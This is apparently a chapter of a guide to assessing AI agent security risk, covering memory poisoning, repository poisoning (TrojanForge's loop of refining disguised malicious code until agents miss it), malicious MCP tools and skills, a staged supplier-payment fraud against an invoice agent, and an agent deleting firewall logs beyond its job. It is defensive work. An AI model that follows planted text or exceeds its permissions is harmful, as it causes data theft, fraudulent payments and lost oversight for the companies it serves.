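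Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identified four channels through which text becomes a lasting note:

- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given.
- The developer's instructions tell the agent to save anything relevant or important, and the model decides that the planted text qualifies.
- The software condenses a long history into a summary and saves it. An attacker can add enough text to trigger this step, and can repeat a claim so that it seems important enough to keep.
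- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step the attacker introduced.

Only the first channel needs a command. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a document on network administration describes re-entering a password at a certain website as standard procedure. The attacker owns the site. An agent that saves useful facts about the network may save this claim and later direct an employee to the site. Current agents generally keep no reliable record of where a memory came from, so the agent treats the claim as prior knowledge.

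Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases involving files, web pages, email, calendars, workplace chat, scripts and skills. Both agents ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B. Each test had two sessions. In the first, the agent did an ordinary task that exposed it to planted text, and another model checked whether the attacker's message had reached the agent's memory. In the second, a user asked a related question, and the researchers checked whether the message affected the response. The "used later" figures count only cases where the agent had stored the message.

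| Attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, used later | Hermes, stored | Hermes, used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user next says yes | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact in ordinary prose | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
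| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Task that the agent saves as a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Across the two agents, the averages are 50.5% for storage and 41.1% for later use. Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives the share of attempts that succeeded at both stages, which was about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Since the model was the same, the gap comes from how the agents handle memory. The features that help Hermes remember useful things also make it easier to poison. It saves information more readily, condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, and places its saved memory in the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool to find an old note.

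The exact rates may not carry over to other agents because the study used only one model. For email, chat and web pages, it also gave the agent the planted text directly, labelled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it with a tool.

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best caught 84.4% of attacks that used commands or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts, past tasks or procedures. Adapting it to memory attacks did not raise its overall detection rate.

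Companies are already trying to manipulate AI assistants into promoting them. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's AI assistant with a request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These figures count attempts and do not show how many assistants complied.

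### Code repositories

A code repository holds a project's programs, tests, settings and documentation. A programming agent reads these files and often runs them, so planted material can mislead the model or execute directly. Researchers had already poisoned repositories by hand, through configuration files, code comments, issue requests and test logs. Yang, Hou and colleagues automated the process with a system called TrojanForge (*Trojan Horse*, 2026).

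1. The system gives the target agent an ordinary task in a clean repository and records which parts of the code the task reaches.
2. It tells a reviewing model that malicious code is hidden somewhere in those parts and asks for a list of the most suspicious places. It then chooses places from the bottom of the list.
3. It plants disguised code there and runs the task again. If the agent notices, the system uses the agent's stated reasons to improve the next disguise, and it saves successful disguises for use in other repositories.

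Yang and colleagues started with 136 clean repositories in nine programming languages. They tried to make each agent cause four kinds of harm: sending out private data, deleting files, changing security settings and installing a backdoor (a hidden way back into the software). They counted an attack as successful only if an automatic check found that the harm had occurred in the test copy.

| Agent and model | Data theft | File deletion | Changed settings | Backdoor | Overall |
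|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's agent, V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |
| All four | 56% | 55% | 79% | 96% | 71.6% |

These rates assume an attacker who can test the attack repeatedly on the same agent the victim uses. TrojanForge needed about eight trials per repository for data theft and file deletion, and about five for backdoors. Planting the code at random with a single disguise succeeded only 2.9% of the time for data theft on DeepSeek's agent, and never for file deletion. Repeated testing is a realistic assumption, though, because anyone can obtain these agents.

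Yang and colleagues used the 384 successful repositories as a test set for other combinations of agent and model. Attacks made for one agent still worked on others in 59% of data theft cases and 36% of backdoor cases. The average success rate varied by 22 to 31 percentage points between models in the same harness, but by at most 9.1 points between harnesses running the same model. Opus 4.8 was the most resistant of the four models compared, with an attack success rate of 28% to 29% in every harness.

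In the inventory, a repository's writers include everyone whose changes the maintainers have accepted and everyone who wrote the outside code it brings in. When a developer downloads a stranger's project and asks an agent to get it running, the stranger may have written the whole project.

### Tool descriptions and installable skills

The harness lists the available tools in the prompt, so whoever wrote a tool's description can add text that the model reads before the task begins, even if the task never uses that tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that misleading descriptions make an agent's choice of tools unreliable, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A tool's reply can also contain instructions to the model.

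Many tools come from outside the company through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call tools on other people's servers. Developers usually install these servers straight from a code repository, and no central body has to review them first.

Installable skills give outsiders even more influence over an agent. An Agent Skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts for the agent to run. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now use it. The agent sees each skill's name and short description in advance, and loads the full instructions when it decides the skill is relevant.

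*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with the ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024. A plugin had to declare the operations it could perform, ran on its provider's servers and passed a review before publication. A skill need not make a binding declaration of what it will access, may run code on the user's own machine, and can appear in the main community marketplaces without review. Telling the model to ignore instructions in data does not help against a malicious skill, because a skill consists of instructions the user chose to install. The user approves the skill once, and that approval also covers its later actions. In December 2025, researchers used a modified skill to exploit this gap and run working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

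Li and colleagues also collect evidence of the problem's scale. A January 2026 scan of 42,447 skills found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of them, though a weakness may be an honest mistake. In February, attackers compromised at least 1,184 skills in a large marketplace to steal credentials. In July, a campaign that collected keys and tokens from developers' computers reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

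An inventory should list each tool and skill, its publisher and its current version. OpenAI recommends that companies give each one an internal owner and prefer skills they maintain themselves. It also recommends a new review whenever a tool changes significantly, since an update might let a read-only tool send data out.

### Messages from other agents

A message from one agent to another may contain text from anything the sender has read. Suppose a research agent reads a stranger's web page and sends a summary to a purchasing agent. The purchasing agent can verify that the message came from the research agent, but that does not make the web page reliable. In the inventory, the message should rank no higher than the least trusted source behind it.

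Companies can overlook this because trust between agents often develops gradually. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop questioning it. An attacker who gains control of that agent can then influence all of them. Mistakes can spread the same way without an attacker, as when one agent invents a fact and the next accepts it. Microsoft advises companies to define the trust between agents explicitly. The permissions that let a false message cause harm elsewhere need to be examined separately.

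### Poisoned training data

Everything in the inventory affects an agent while it is running, and removing the text removes its direct influence. Poisoned training data changes the model itself, so there may be nothing left to delete. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed that poisoned text an agent reads can end up poisoning a model's training data. They planted instructions in web pages and tool results that a "teacher" agent encountered while recording example tasks, then trained a smaller model on those examples. The rate at which the smaller model followed the same planted text rose from 17% to 100% in a test of tool use and from 41% to about 92% in a test of web browsing. A company that only uses a finished model has to rely on the supplier to prevent this. But if it trains a model on its own agents' records, everyone who can write to those agents' sources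 can also influence the training.

### The invoice agent's inventory

The invoice agent reads four sources. In this example, staff file the contracts and set up new suppliers in the database.

| | Mailbox | Supplier database | Contracts folder | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Anyone who knows the address | Staff, and the two agents acting on suppliers' emails | Staff, who file documents that suppliers may have drafted | The invoice agent, drawing on anything it has read |
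| Authentication | Partial: the mail server can check the sender's domain, but a thief may be using a supplier's real account | Yes, for staff and agents, but not for the supplier whose details they enter | Yes, for staff, but not for a document's author | Yes, for the agent, but not for the people whose claims it records |
| Lifetime | Until someone deletes the email | Until someone corrects the entry | Usually as long as the contract | Until someone deletes the note |
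| Other readers | Later invoice tasks, if they search old mail | Every later task for that supplier | Every later task for that supplier | Later invoice tasks and the supplier-records agent |
| Decisions | Whether to pay, how much, and whether to propose new bank details | Which account receives the money | Whether the price is right | Whether to propose and approve new bank details |

The notes might look like the safest of the four, since only the company's own agent can write to them. In practice they are as open as the mailbox, because the agent writes down what suppliers tell it. A patient thief could use them like this:

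1. The thief, who has taken over a supplier's email account, sends a routine question about an old invoice. The message mentions in passing that the supplier will soon change banks, and that someone in the company's accounts department has already confirmed this by phone.
2. The invoice agent answers the question and saves a note for future tasks: "Supplier changing banks. Confirmed by phone with accounts."
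3. Three weeks later, the thief emails the new account number. The agent looks up the supplier in its notes and finds the confirmation there in its own words. It proposes the change and records the phone call as the reason.
4. The supplier-records agent, which never reads the mailbox, finds the reason in the notes and approves the change. The supplier's next payment goes to the thief.

Neither email contains a command to remember anything or to break a rule. The closest attack in Dash and colleagues' tests is the false fact written in ordinary prose, which succeeded at both stages about 0.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes. The company's risk therefore depends a good deal on how freely its agent saves notes and how it retrieves them.

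The wording of the note also matters. "An email from the supplier's address says accounts confirmed the change by phone" would show that the confirmation was only a claim. The shorter note omits the source, so even if an employee later recognised the first email as fraudulent and deleted it, the false confirmation would remain and nothing would connect it to the email.

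## List the worst actions one agent can complete

The inventory shows which sources an attacker could use to mislead an agent. Next, the team assumes that an attacker has succeeded and lists what the agent could then do. At this step, the team considers how much harm a deceived or mistaken agent could do, not how likely it is to misbehave.

Likelihood is hard to estimate for any particular agent. Dash and colleagues' memory attacks worked far more often on one agent than on another running the same model, and a new model or a reworded attack could change the rates again. Permissions are easier to establish. A team can find out exactly which payments an agent can submit, and the answer is the same whether a forged email, a poisoned note or an honest mistake leads to the payment. Model upgrades are another reason to start with permissions. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's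 deputy security chief, reports that an incident-response agent began doing something new after a model upgrade alone, and advises companies to limit access and actions instead of relying on what today's model seems able to do.

Records of ordinary use are a poor substitute for this list, because an attacker will not choose an agent's actions in the usual proportions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify about a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and the researchers could examine each call only in isolation. They also warn that the averages can hide riskier deployments.

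The list shows where limits matter most, not how likely each action is. Almost any useful tool could do serious harm in some circumstances, so a company that rejected every agent with a bad worst case would never deploy one. The company considers likelihood later, when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

### The permissions actually in force

The team should work from the tools in the harness, the credential behind each tool, and the settings on the systems that accept those credentials, because an agent may be able to do much more than its job description covers. For the invoice agent, the team should check the €10,000 limit in the payment system itself, since a design document may be out of date.

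IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore, separates tools that only read from tools that also write. It also separates tools confined to an isolated test environment from those that reach the company's own systems or outside services. The tool list is least informative for an agent that operates a browser or a whole computer, because it can do almost anything a person could at the same screen. Clinton points out that a company can remove the "delete" action from an agent's tools and still lose data if the agent can use an engineer's logged-in browser.

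An agent can have permissions that nobody chose to give it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention "unintended role inheritance" as one cause. If an administrator adds an agent to a finance group, for example, the agent receives every permission the group has, including any that someone adds later for a colleague. An agent can also keep permissions it no longer needs when a system checks them only at start-up.

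To show how an agent's permissions can exceed its job, the agencies describe an agent that has write access across the file system so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Deleting firewall logs belongs on the list of what the agent can do, even though no description of its job would have mentioned it.

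The team also needs to know whose identity the agent uses. If it works under an employee's login, the list has to cover everything the employee can do.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's enterprise guide, published in August 2026, offers three measures for comparing agents. Its example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, which need separate approval before they are sent.

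| Measure | Definition | Customer-case agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The data, systems, actions and destinations the agent can get at | Sensitive customer records and messages to outsiders |
| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible after enforced controls have done their work | Disclosure of the records by any route that needs no approval |
| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required | An unsent draft, or a disclosure if such a route exists |

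The reachable surface is usually the largest of the three and the easiest to list. Only enforced controls reduce the effective blast radius. An instruction telling the agent not to share customer records does not count as one, because an attacker may get the model to ignore or misapply it.

The most an agent can do on its own depends on where it has to stop for approval. Suppose the company's payment system halted after every 50 payments until a manager released the next batch. The invoice agent could then complete €500,000 of payments on its own. The total could be higher, because a manager who released batches without checking them would allow another €500,000 each time. The manager also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, since whatever misled the agent may also mislead a manager who sees only its explanation.

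### Four questions for a first review

Clinton describes four questions that Anthropic's security team asks about each proposed agent as a quick first pass before the more detailed work on individual tools.

| Question | Answer for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it take in? | Email from anyone, and records and notes that draw on email |
| What actions can it take, and on whose behalf? | It sends email, proposes new bank details and submits payments, all for the company |
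| What is the blast radius if it goes wrong? | The whole payment account, and every contract and bank detail it can read |
| What can the company observe? | Its actions appear in the logs, but no staff are working between 18:00 and 08:00 |

Clinton suggests a quick way to estimate the blast radius, which is to multiply scope by severity. Scope ranges from a single file to the whole organisation. Severity rises from an anomaly to an annoyance, then a data exposure, then a true incident. Because scope and severity are grades rather than quantities, their product only ranks agents. It can also understate a narrow but serious case, such as a single file that contains an administrator's password.

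Clinton says an agent that isn't exposed to untrusted content has almost no agent-specific risk, and the company should approve it quickly. That is reasonable for prompt injection, but it understates the risk that the agent will make a mistake. OpenAI's invoice agent had not read anything hostile when it tried to renew a subscription.

The question about observation matters because agents work fast. Clinton cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report that found organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. An agent that submits a payment every minute could make more than 96,000 payments in that time.

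### Going through the tools one by one

The detailed list has an entry for every tool. *Agent Blast Radius*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, suggests recording each tool's worst action, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the agent needs the tool at all.

1. **Worst arguments.** Arguments are the values the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as an amount or a recipient. A document search that accepts a wildcard might return every document in the store. Some dangerous options are easy to overlook. When Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, checked a browser tool for finding text on a page, an AI reviewer had rated it harmless because it missed an option to write the results to a file.
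2. **Worst volume.** A tool with a small limit per call may have no limit on the number of calls.
3. **Reversibility.** The team notes who could undo the action, how, and at what cost.
4. **Who is harmed.** This may be a customer or supplier who never agreed to deal with an agent.
5. **Time until someone notices.** A log entry counts only if a person or an alarm will respond to it.

The worst volume depends partly on how long the agent can continue unnoticed. If *r* is the number of calls per hour, *t* the hours before anyone intervenes, *a* the largest amount per call and *B* the total available to lose, then the worst total is

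W = min(r × t × a, B).

The smaller of the two figures is the effective limit. For money, *B* might be an account balance. For records, *B* is the number of records the agent can reach, and a single call may take them all.

A tool that can have several effects should take the rating of its worst one. *L3M* (2026), a design for a harness whose agents can extend themselves, automatically calculates each tool's rating from its least reversible effect. A developer may label a tool as less reversible than its calculated rating, but the software does not start if the developer labels it as more reversible.

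The labels that come with a tool are a weaker guide. MCP, for example, lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own draft ratings for 481 tools and found that they differed for 118. In 20 cases, the server's labels would have let a tool run without the approval that the researchers' rating called for.

### Reversibility and disclosure

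Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them. They applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery takes | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | 62.1% |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | 5.8% |
| Compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | 3.4% |
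| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | 21.5% |

More than a fifth of the tools could do something irreversible, whereas Anthropic found that fewer than one call in a hundred did. The studies used different definitions and tools, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but it is unsurprising that agents seldom use their most dangerous abilities. Waghmare and Sufi's ratings are also provisional. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a less recoverable class and six moved to a more recoverable one.

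An action is fully restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state, the person or agent undoing the action already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A payment is not fully restorable, because the company cannot take money back out of a supplier's account. It can only seek compensation, such as a refund or a credit against the next invoice. The payment is compensable if the supplier has agreed to that in advance, and hard to recover if the company has to ask and perhaps argue.

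Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi edited test files as an agent might, added a colleague's later edit, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A more careful merge preserved the later edit when it was in a different paragraph from the first, and left the file alone when both edits affected the same line. If the invoice agent's company restored last night's supplier database, it would likewise lose any genuine changes staff had made since.

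Disclosure to outsiders belongs in the irreversible class. A sender may be able to delete a message, but the recipient may already have read or copied it. Similarly, *L3M*'s undo function restores the agent's own state but "cannot recall what the world already saw." A company can prevent some later harm by replacing a leaked password, but it cannot take back a price that a competitor has seen.

Some tools disclose information while appearing only to read it. A request for a web page sends the page's address to an outside server, and an attacker may get the agent to put private data in that address. Waghmare and Sufi examined recordings of 29 successful attacks on test agents. A rule requiring the agent to stop and ask before any change would have paused it at the harmful action in 18 of them. A rule that also treated web requests as possible disclosures, once the agent had read some data,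 would have paused it at the harmful action in all 29.

### Working back from losses

A team can also begin with the outcomes the company most wants to avoid and ask which actions could lead to them. Safety engineers do this for aircraft and self-driving cars using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA for agents because many of the risks come from interactions between parts that each work properly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to apply it to the most advanced AI systems.

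*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, so the cars could not be driven off at the other side, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries had worked as designed, so an engineer looking for a faulty part would have found none, as with Hardy's compiler.

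STPA has four steps.

1. The team lists the losses that would be unacceptable to anyone with a stake in the system, then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss under the worst outside conditions. The company cannot control whether a supplier returns a mistaken payment, but it can control whether the payment leaves the account, so the hazard is the payment.
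2. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the commands that go down and the feedback that comes back.
3. For each command, the team asks when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would create a hazard.
4. The team works out how each of those unsafe actions could come about, for example through false feedback or a flawed rule.

The third step uses a fixed list of four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the invoice agent's command to submit a payment, the answers might be:

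| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give the command | A genuine invoice goes unpaid and the supplier stops deliveries |
| The agent gives the command | The company pays for goods that never arrived |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before it has compared the price with the contract |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, since a single payment has no duration |

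Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method. The team doing the analysis keeps an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may fail or may not suit the situation. Leveson and Thomas also report that, in comparisons, STPA has found every problem that older methods found, plus many others, at a lower cost. They teach the method, so readers may want to treat that claim with some caution.

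#### A calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) applies a short version of STPA to an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent has tools to list events, change an event and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. With no attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague an explanation that mentions the appointment.

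Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected, including the user and the other attendees, and ask what each of them values. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The attendees value timely news, so another is finding out about a change too late. They trace each loss to behaviour that could cause it and derive two requirements. The agent must leave private information out of its emails unless the user explicitly allows it, and it must promptly tell every attendee about a change.

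Those requirements are still too vague for software to enforce, so Doshi and colleagues rewrite them as rules about data and tool calls. An email may include details of an event only if its recipient is attending that event. Each change to an event must lead directly to one email to every attendee. Depending on the case, software outside the agent would block a tool call, require it, allow it without asking the user, or ask the user to confirm it.

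Doshi and colleagues tested the idea with Alloy, a program that checks a logical description of a system. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence of steps that leaked private data in an email. With the rules, it found no such sequence within the length it searched, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the attendees. They tested only the design and had not yet built the software to enforce it. The result also depends on private data being labelled correctly. The researchers argue that the approach suits agents with one narrow task, because nobody can write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything.

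#### What each approach misses

Working forward from tools is quick and produces numbers, such as the most an agent could pay out overnight. It can also reveal details that a diagram of the whole system would probably leave out, such as the file-writing option in the browser tool. But a list of tool calls misses harms caused by calls the agent fails to make, such as an unpaid invoice or an attendee who isn't told about a change. It also tends to miss harms that require several permissions together.

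Working back from losses covers omissions and bad timing, and it includes people outside the company. But it is only as complete as the team's list of losses, and a credential that nobody knows about will not be in the diagram. It also does not show how large a loss could be, since "the company pays money it does not owe" describes both a €50 overpayment and an emptied account.

The team can check each list against the other. If a tool's worst action leads to no loss on the list, the team may have forgotten a loss. If no tool seems able to cause a listed loss, the team may have missed a tool or permission, or the loss may come from something the agent fails to do.

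### The invoice agent alone

The table below covers the invoice agent's tools as if nothing else in the company could act on its output.

| Tool | Worst use | Reversible? | Who is harmed | When someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail, records and contracts | Collects every supplier's contract and bank details | Nothing to reverse while the data stays inside | Nobody yet | Probably never |
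| Send email | Sends that collection to a stranger | No | The suppliers and the company | Perhaps only when someone misuses the data |
| Propose new bank details | Proposes a thief's account for every supplier | Yes, until something approves it | Nobody yet | When someone reviews the proposals |
| Submit payments | Pays suppliers money they are not owed until the account is empty | Mostly, if suppliers cooperate | The company, and suppliers with genuine invoices | Probably the next working morning |
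| Save notes | Records false confirmations for every supplier | Yes, if someone finds them | Anyone affected by later tasks | Possibly weeks later |

The formula gives the worst payment total. If the agent submits one payment a minute during the 14 hours when staff are away, it can make 840 payments of €10,000 each, or €8.4 million in total. The account holds only €3 million, so that is the most the agent can pay out.

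At that speed, the agent would empty the account in five hours, with 300 payments. If it started at 18:00, it would finish at 23:00, nine hours before anyone arrived. It could still empty the account by 08:00 if it made only one payment every 2.8 minutes, or one every 12 minutes over a weekend, from 18:00 on Friday to 08:00 on Monday. The estimate therefore does not depend much on how fast the agent works.

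This can happen without a thief. If the payment system stopped sending confirmations, the agent might conclude that its payments had failed and keep resubmitting them. Each payment would be within the €10,000 limit and go to a genuine supplier, and no control in the example would require the agent to stop.

Because the invoice agent cannot approve new bank details itself, the money would go to accounts the company already had on file. Most of it should be recoverable, since the company knows who received it and could ask for refunds or deduct it from future invoices. The company might still lose whatever went to a supplier that became insolvent or that had sent the misleading invoices itself, and it could not pay its other suppliers until enough money came back. An STPA analysis would not assume that suppliers cooperate, so the full €3 million should stay on the list, with a note that the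 company would probably recover much of it.

The worst disclosure would be an email giving an outsider every supplier's prices, terms and bank details. The agent could send it within minutes, because it can read the contracts folder and the supplier database and can email anyone. A competitor could use the prices in its next bid, and a criminal could use the bank details and contract terms to write convincing invoices to the suppliers' other customers. The €10,000 limit and the account balance do not reduce this harm. Because the harm is harder to express in euros, ranking the agent's worst actions by amount alone would put the €3 million first and might omit the disclosure, although it is the one the company could never reverse.

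## Find the harms that appear only when permissions are combined

A list of each tool's worst use can miss harms that require two or more permissions. The invoice agent can disclose suppliers' prices only because it can both read contracts and send email.

An access review usually checks whether a program needs each permission, and the invoice agent needs both, so the review can miss the harm they allow together. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that credentials have the same gap. A token can record that an agent may read documents and may send email, but it does not record that the agent must not combine the two to move confidential data out.

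Harms from combined permissions are easier to overlook when the tools come from different suppliers. A reviewer might reasonably approve a tool that fetches web pages, because it cannot open a user's private files, and might approve a file reader too when reviewing it separately. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) searched 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for any that could serve in a three-stage theft, in which the agent reads an outsider's text, collects private data and sends it out. They found 1,062 such tools (8.7%) on 370 servers (27.2%). They assessed each tool individually, so the figures do not show how many people have installed a dangerous combination.

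Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a very small example to prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. One agent has a first permission, another has a second, and a forbidden outcome requires both. Certifying each agent separately therefore doesn't establish that the whole system is safe. Spera acknowledges that security engineers have studied this kind of problem for decades. Steps that depend on several earlier ones are also common in ordinary work, appearing in 42.6% of the 900 multi-tool tasks that Spera examined from two public benchmarks.

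### The lethal trifecta

The best-known quick check comes from a blog post of June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

If an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out, an attacker who controls some of that content may be able to make the agent send out the private data. Sending data out doesn't require email, since loading an image or offering the user a link to click can be enough. A single product can have all three properties. GitHub's MCP server could read issues filed by strangers, open private repositories, and propose code changes that exposed their contents.

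Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They cannot do that for users who assemble the combination from several companies' tools, so he advises those users to avoid it altogether. The invoice agent has all three properties.

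The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an agent can do serious harm without disclosing anything. Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for agents, describes an insurer's claims agent that reads a false claim with hidden instructions to approve it and pay €4,800 to the attacker's account. The agent pays, and no confidential data leaves the insurer. In another example, planted text makes the agent look up all previous claims one at a time until the lookup service restricts the account, which blocks legitimate claims. Blue41 has a product to sell, but Willison (2025) also acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft and leaves out "even nastier risks" from agents with tools.

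### The Rule of Two

That post was a response to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which widens the trifecta. The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session (a run that starts with a fresh context). It is meant to apply until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

| Property | Invoice agent | Supplier-records agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: processes untrustworthy inputs | Yes, email from anyone | Yes, if the team traces the notes back to suppliers' emails |
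| B: has access to sensitive systems or private data | Yes, contracts, bank details and payments | Yes, suppliers' bank details |
| C: changes state or communicates externally | Yes, it pays and sends email | Yes, it approves changes |

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

Meta illustrates the choices with an assistant that manages someone's inbox. The developer could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real data. Removing C could mean letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or having a person approve each draft. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the open web without access to anything private, then lose the ability to communicate when it gains access to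 internal systems. Any planted text would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send the private data out.

The rule answers much of the objection to the trifecta. The insurer's claims agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' claims, has access to the payout system and makes payments. Willison welcomed the change but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the overlap of A and C "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

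The reply is consistent, but it makes the rule depend heavily on how a team interprets "sensitive". A team that thinks only of confidential data could still miss a fraudulent payment. The rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes, as Meta acknowledges, so it would not address an invoice agent that resubmits payments it has mistakenly classified as failed.

Shared notes are another weak point. A team that considered the notes internal would count only B and C for the supplier-records agent and let it run unsupervised. The session limit does not help, because notes carry an outsider's claims from one session into the next. Both of the company's agents work in the background from 18:00 to 08:00, when stopping for human approval would be disruptive. Meta says the rule fits poorly in such cases.

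### A systematic search

The two screens take a few minutes, but they don't show which tool calls cause the harm or in what order. A team can find that out by describing the agent's state with a few yes-or-no facts. It can start with two, whether the agent holds private data and whether untrusted content has entered its context.

1. Start from the state in which the agent has read nothing.
2. Try each tool in turn. A tool that reads may move the agent into a new state, and a tool that acts may cause harm.
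3. Mark every action that would be harmful in that state if an attacker were steering the agent.
4. Repeat from each new state until no tool leads to another one.

The search assumes that the model might call any permitted tool at any moment. Predicting its actual choices would be more precise, but Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *SoK* that no checker can do this for every possible agent. If one existed, someone could build an agent that runs an arbitrary program and takes a forbidden action only when the program finishes. The checker could then be used to determine whether any program finishes, which is the halting problem and has no general solution. The state search avoids this problem by considering only what the permissions allow, but it produces some false alarms because it marks routes that the model might never take.

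The invoice agent has eight tools. Four read something (mail, the supplier database, contracts and notes) and four act.

| State | Send email | Submit payments | Propose bank details | Save notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has read nothing | No attacker influence | No attacker influence | No attacker influence | No attacker influence |
| Untrusted content only | Deceives suppliers in the company's name | Pays money not owed | Proposes a thief's account | Records a false confirmation |
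| Private data only | The agent never enters this state | The agent never enters this state | The agent never enters this state | The agent never enters this state |
| Both | Discloses the private data | Pays money not owed | Proposes a thief's account | Records a false confirmation |

The third row is empty because the sources of private data in the inventory (the database, the contracts folder and the notes) all contain text that an outsider could have influenced. Reading any one of them puts the agent straight into the last state. The shortest route to disclosure therefore takes two calls, one to open a contract that contains planted text and one to send an email, and closing the mailbox to strangers would not block this route.

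A real review needs more than two facts. It might need to distinguish prices from bank details, for example, or a supplier's email from a stranger's. Each additional fact doubles the number of possible states.

| Yes-or-no facts | Possible states | Checks with eight tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8,388,608 |

Each added agent multiplies the number of joint states. Two agents with ten facts each have 1,048,576, and a third brings the number to about 1.07 billion. People cannot judge that many cases one by one, so the team writes general rules for what counts as harmful and has a program apply them. The program also needs a description of what each tool does. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP require labels for each tool's capabilities, confidentiality and level of trust.

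A much faster method works if facts can only accumulate. Spera starts with what the agents can already do, adds everything those abilities make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. With 20 facts, this takes at most 20 rounds, and it correctly handles outcomes that need several permissions at once. The team still needs the full search for an agent that can lose abilities, such as one that gives up external communication before it opens internal files, because the order of events then matters.

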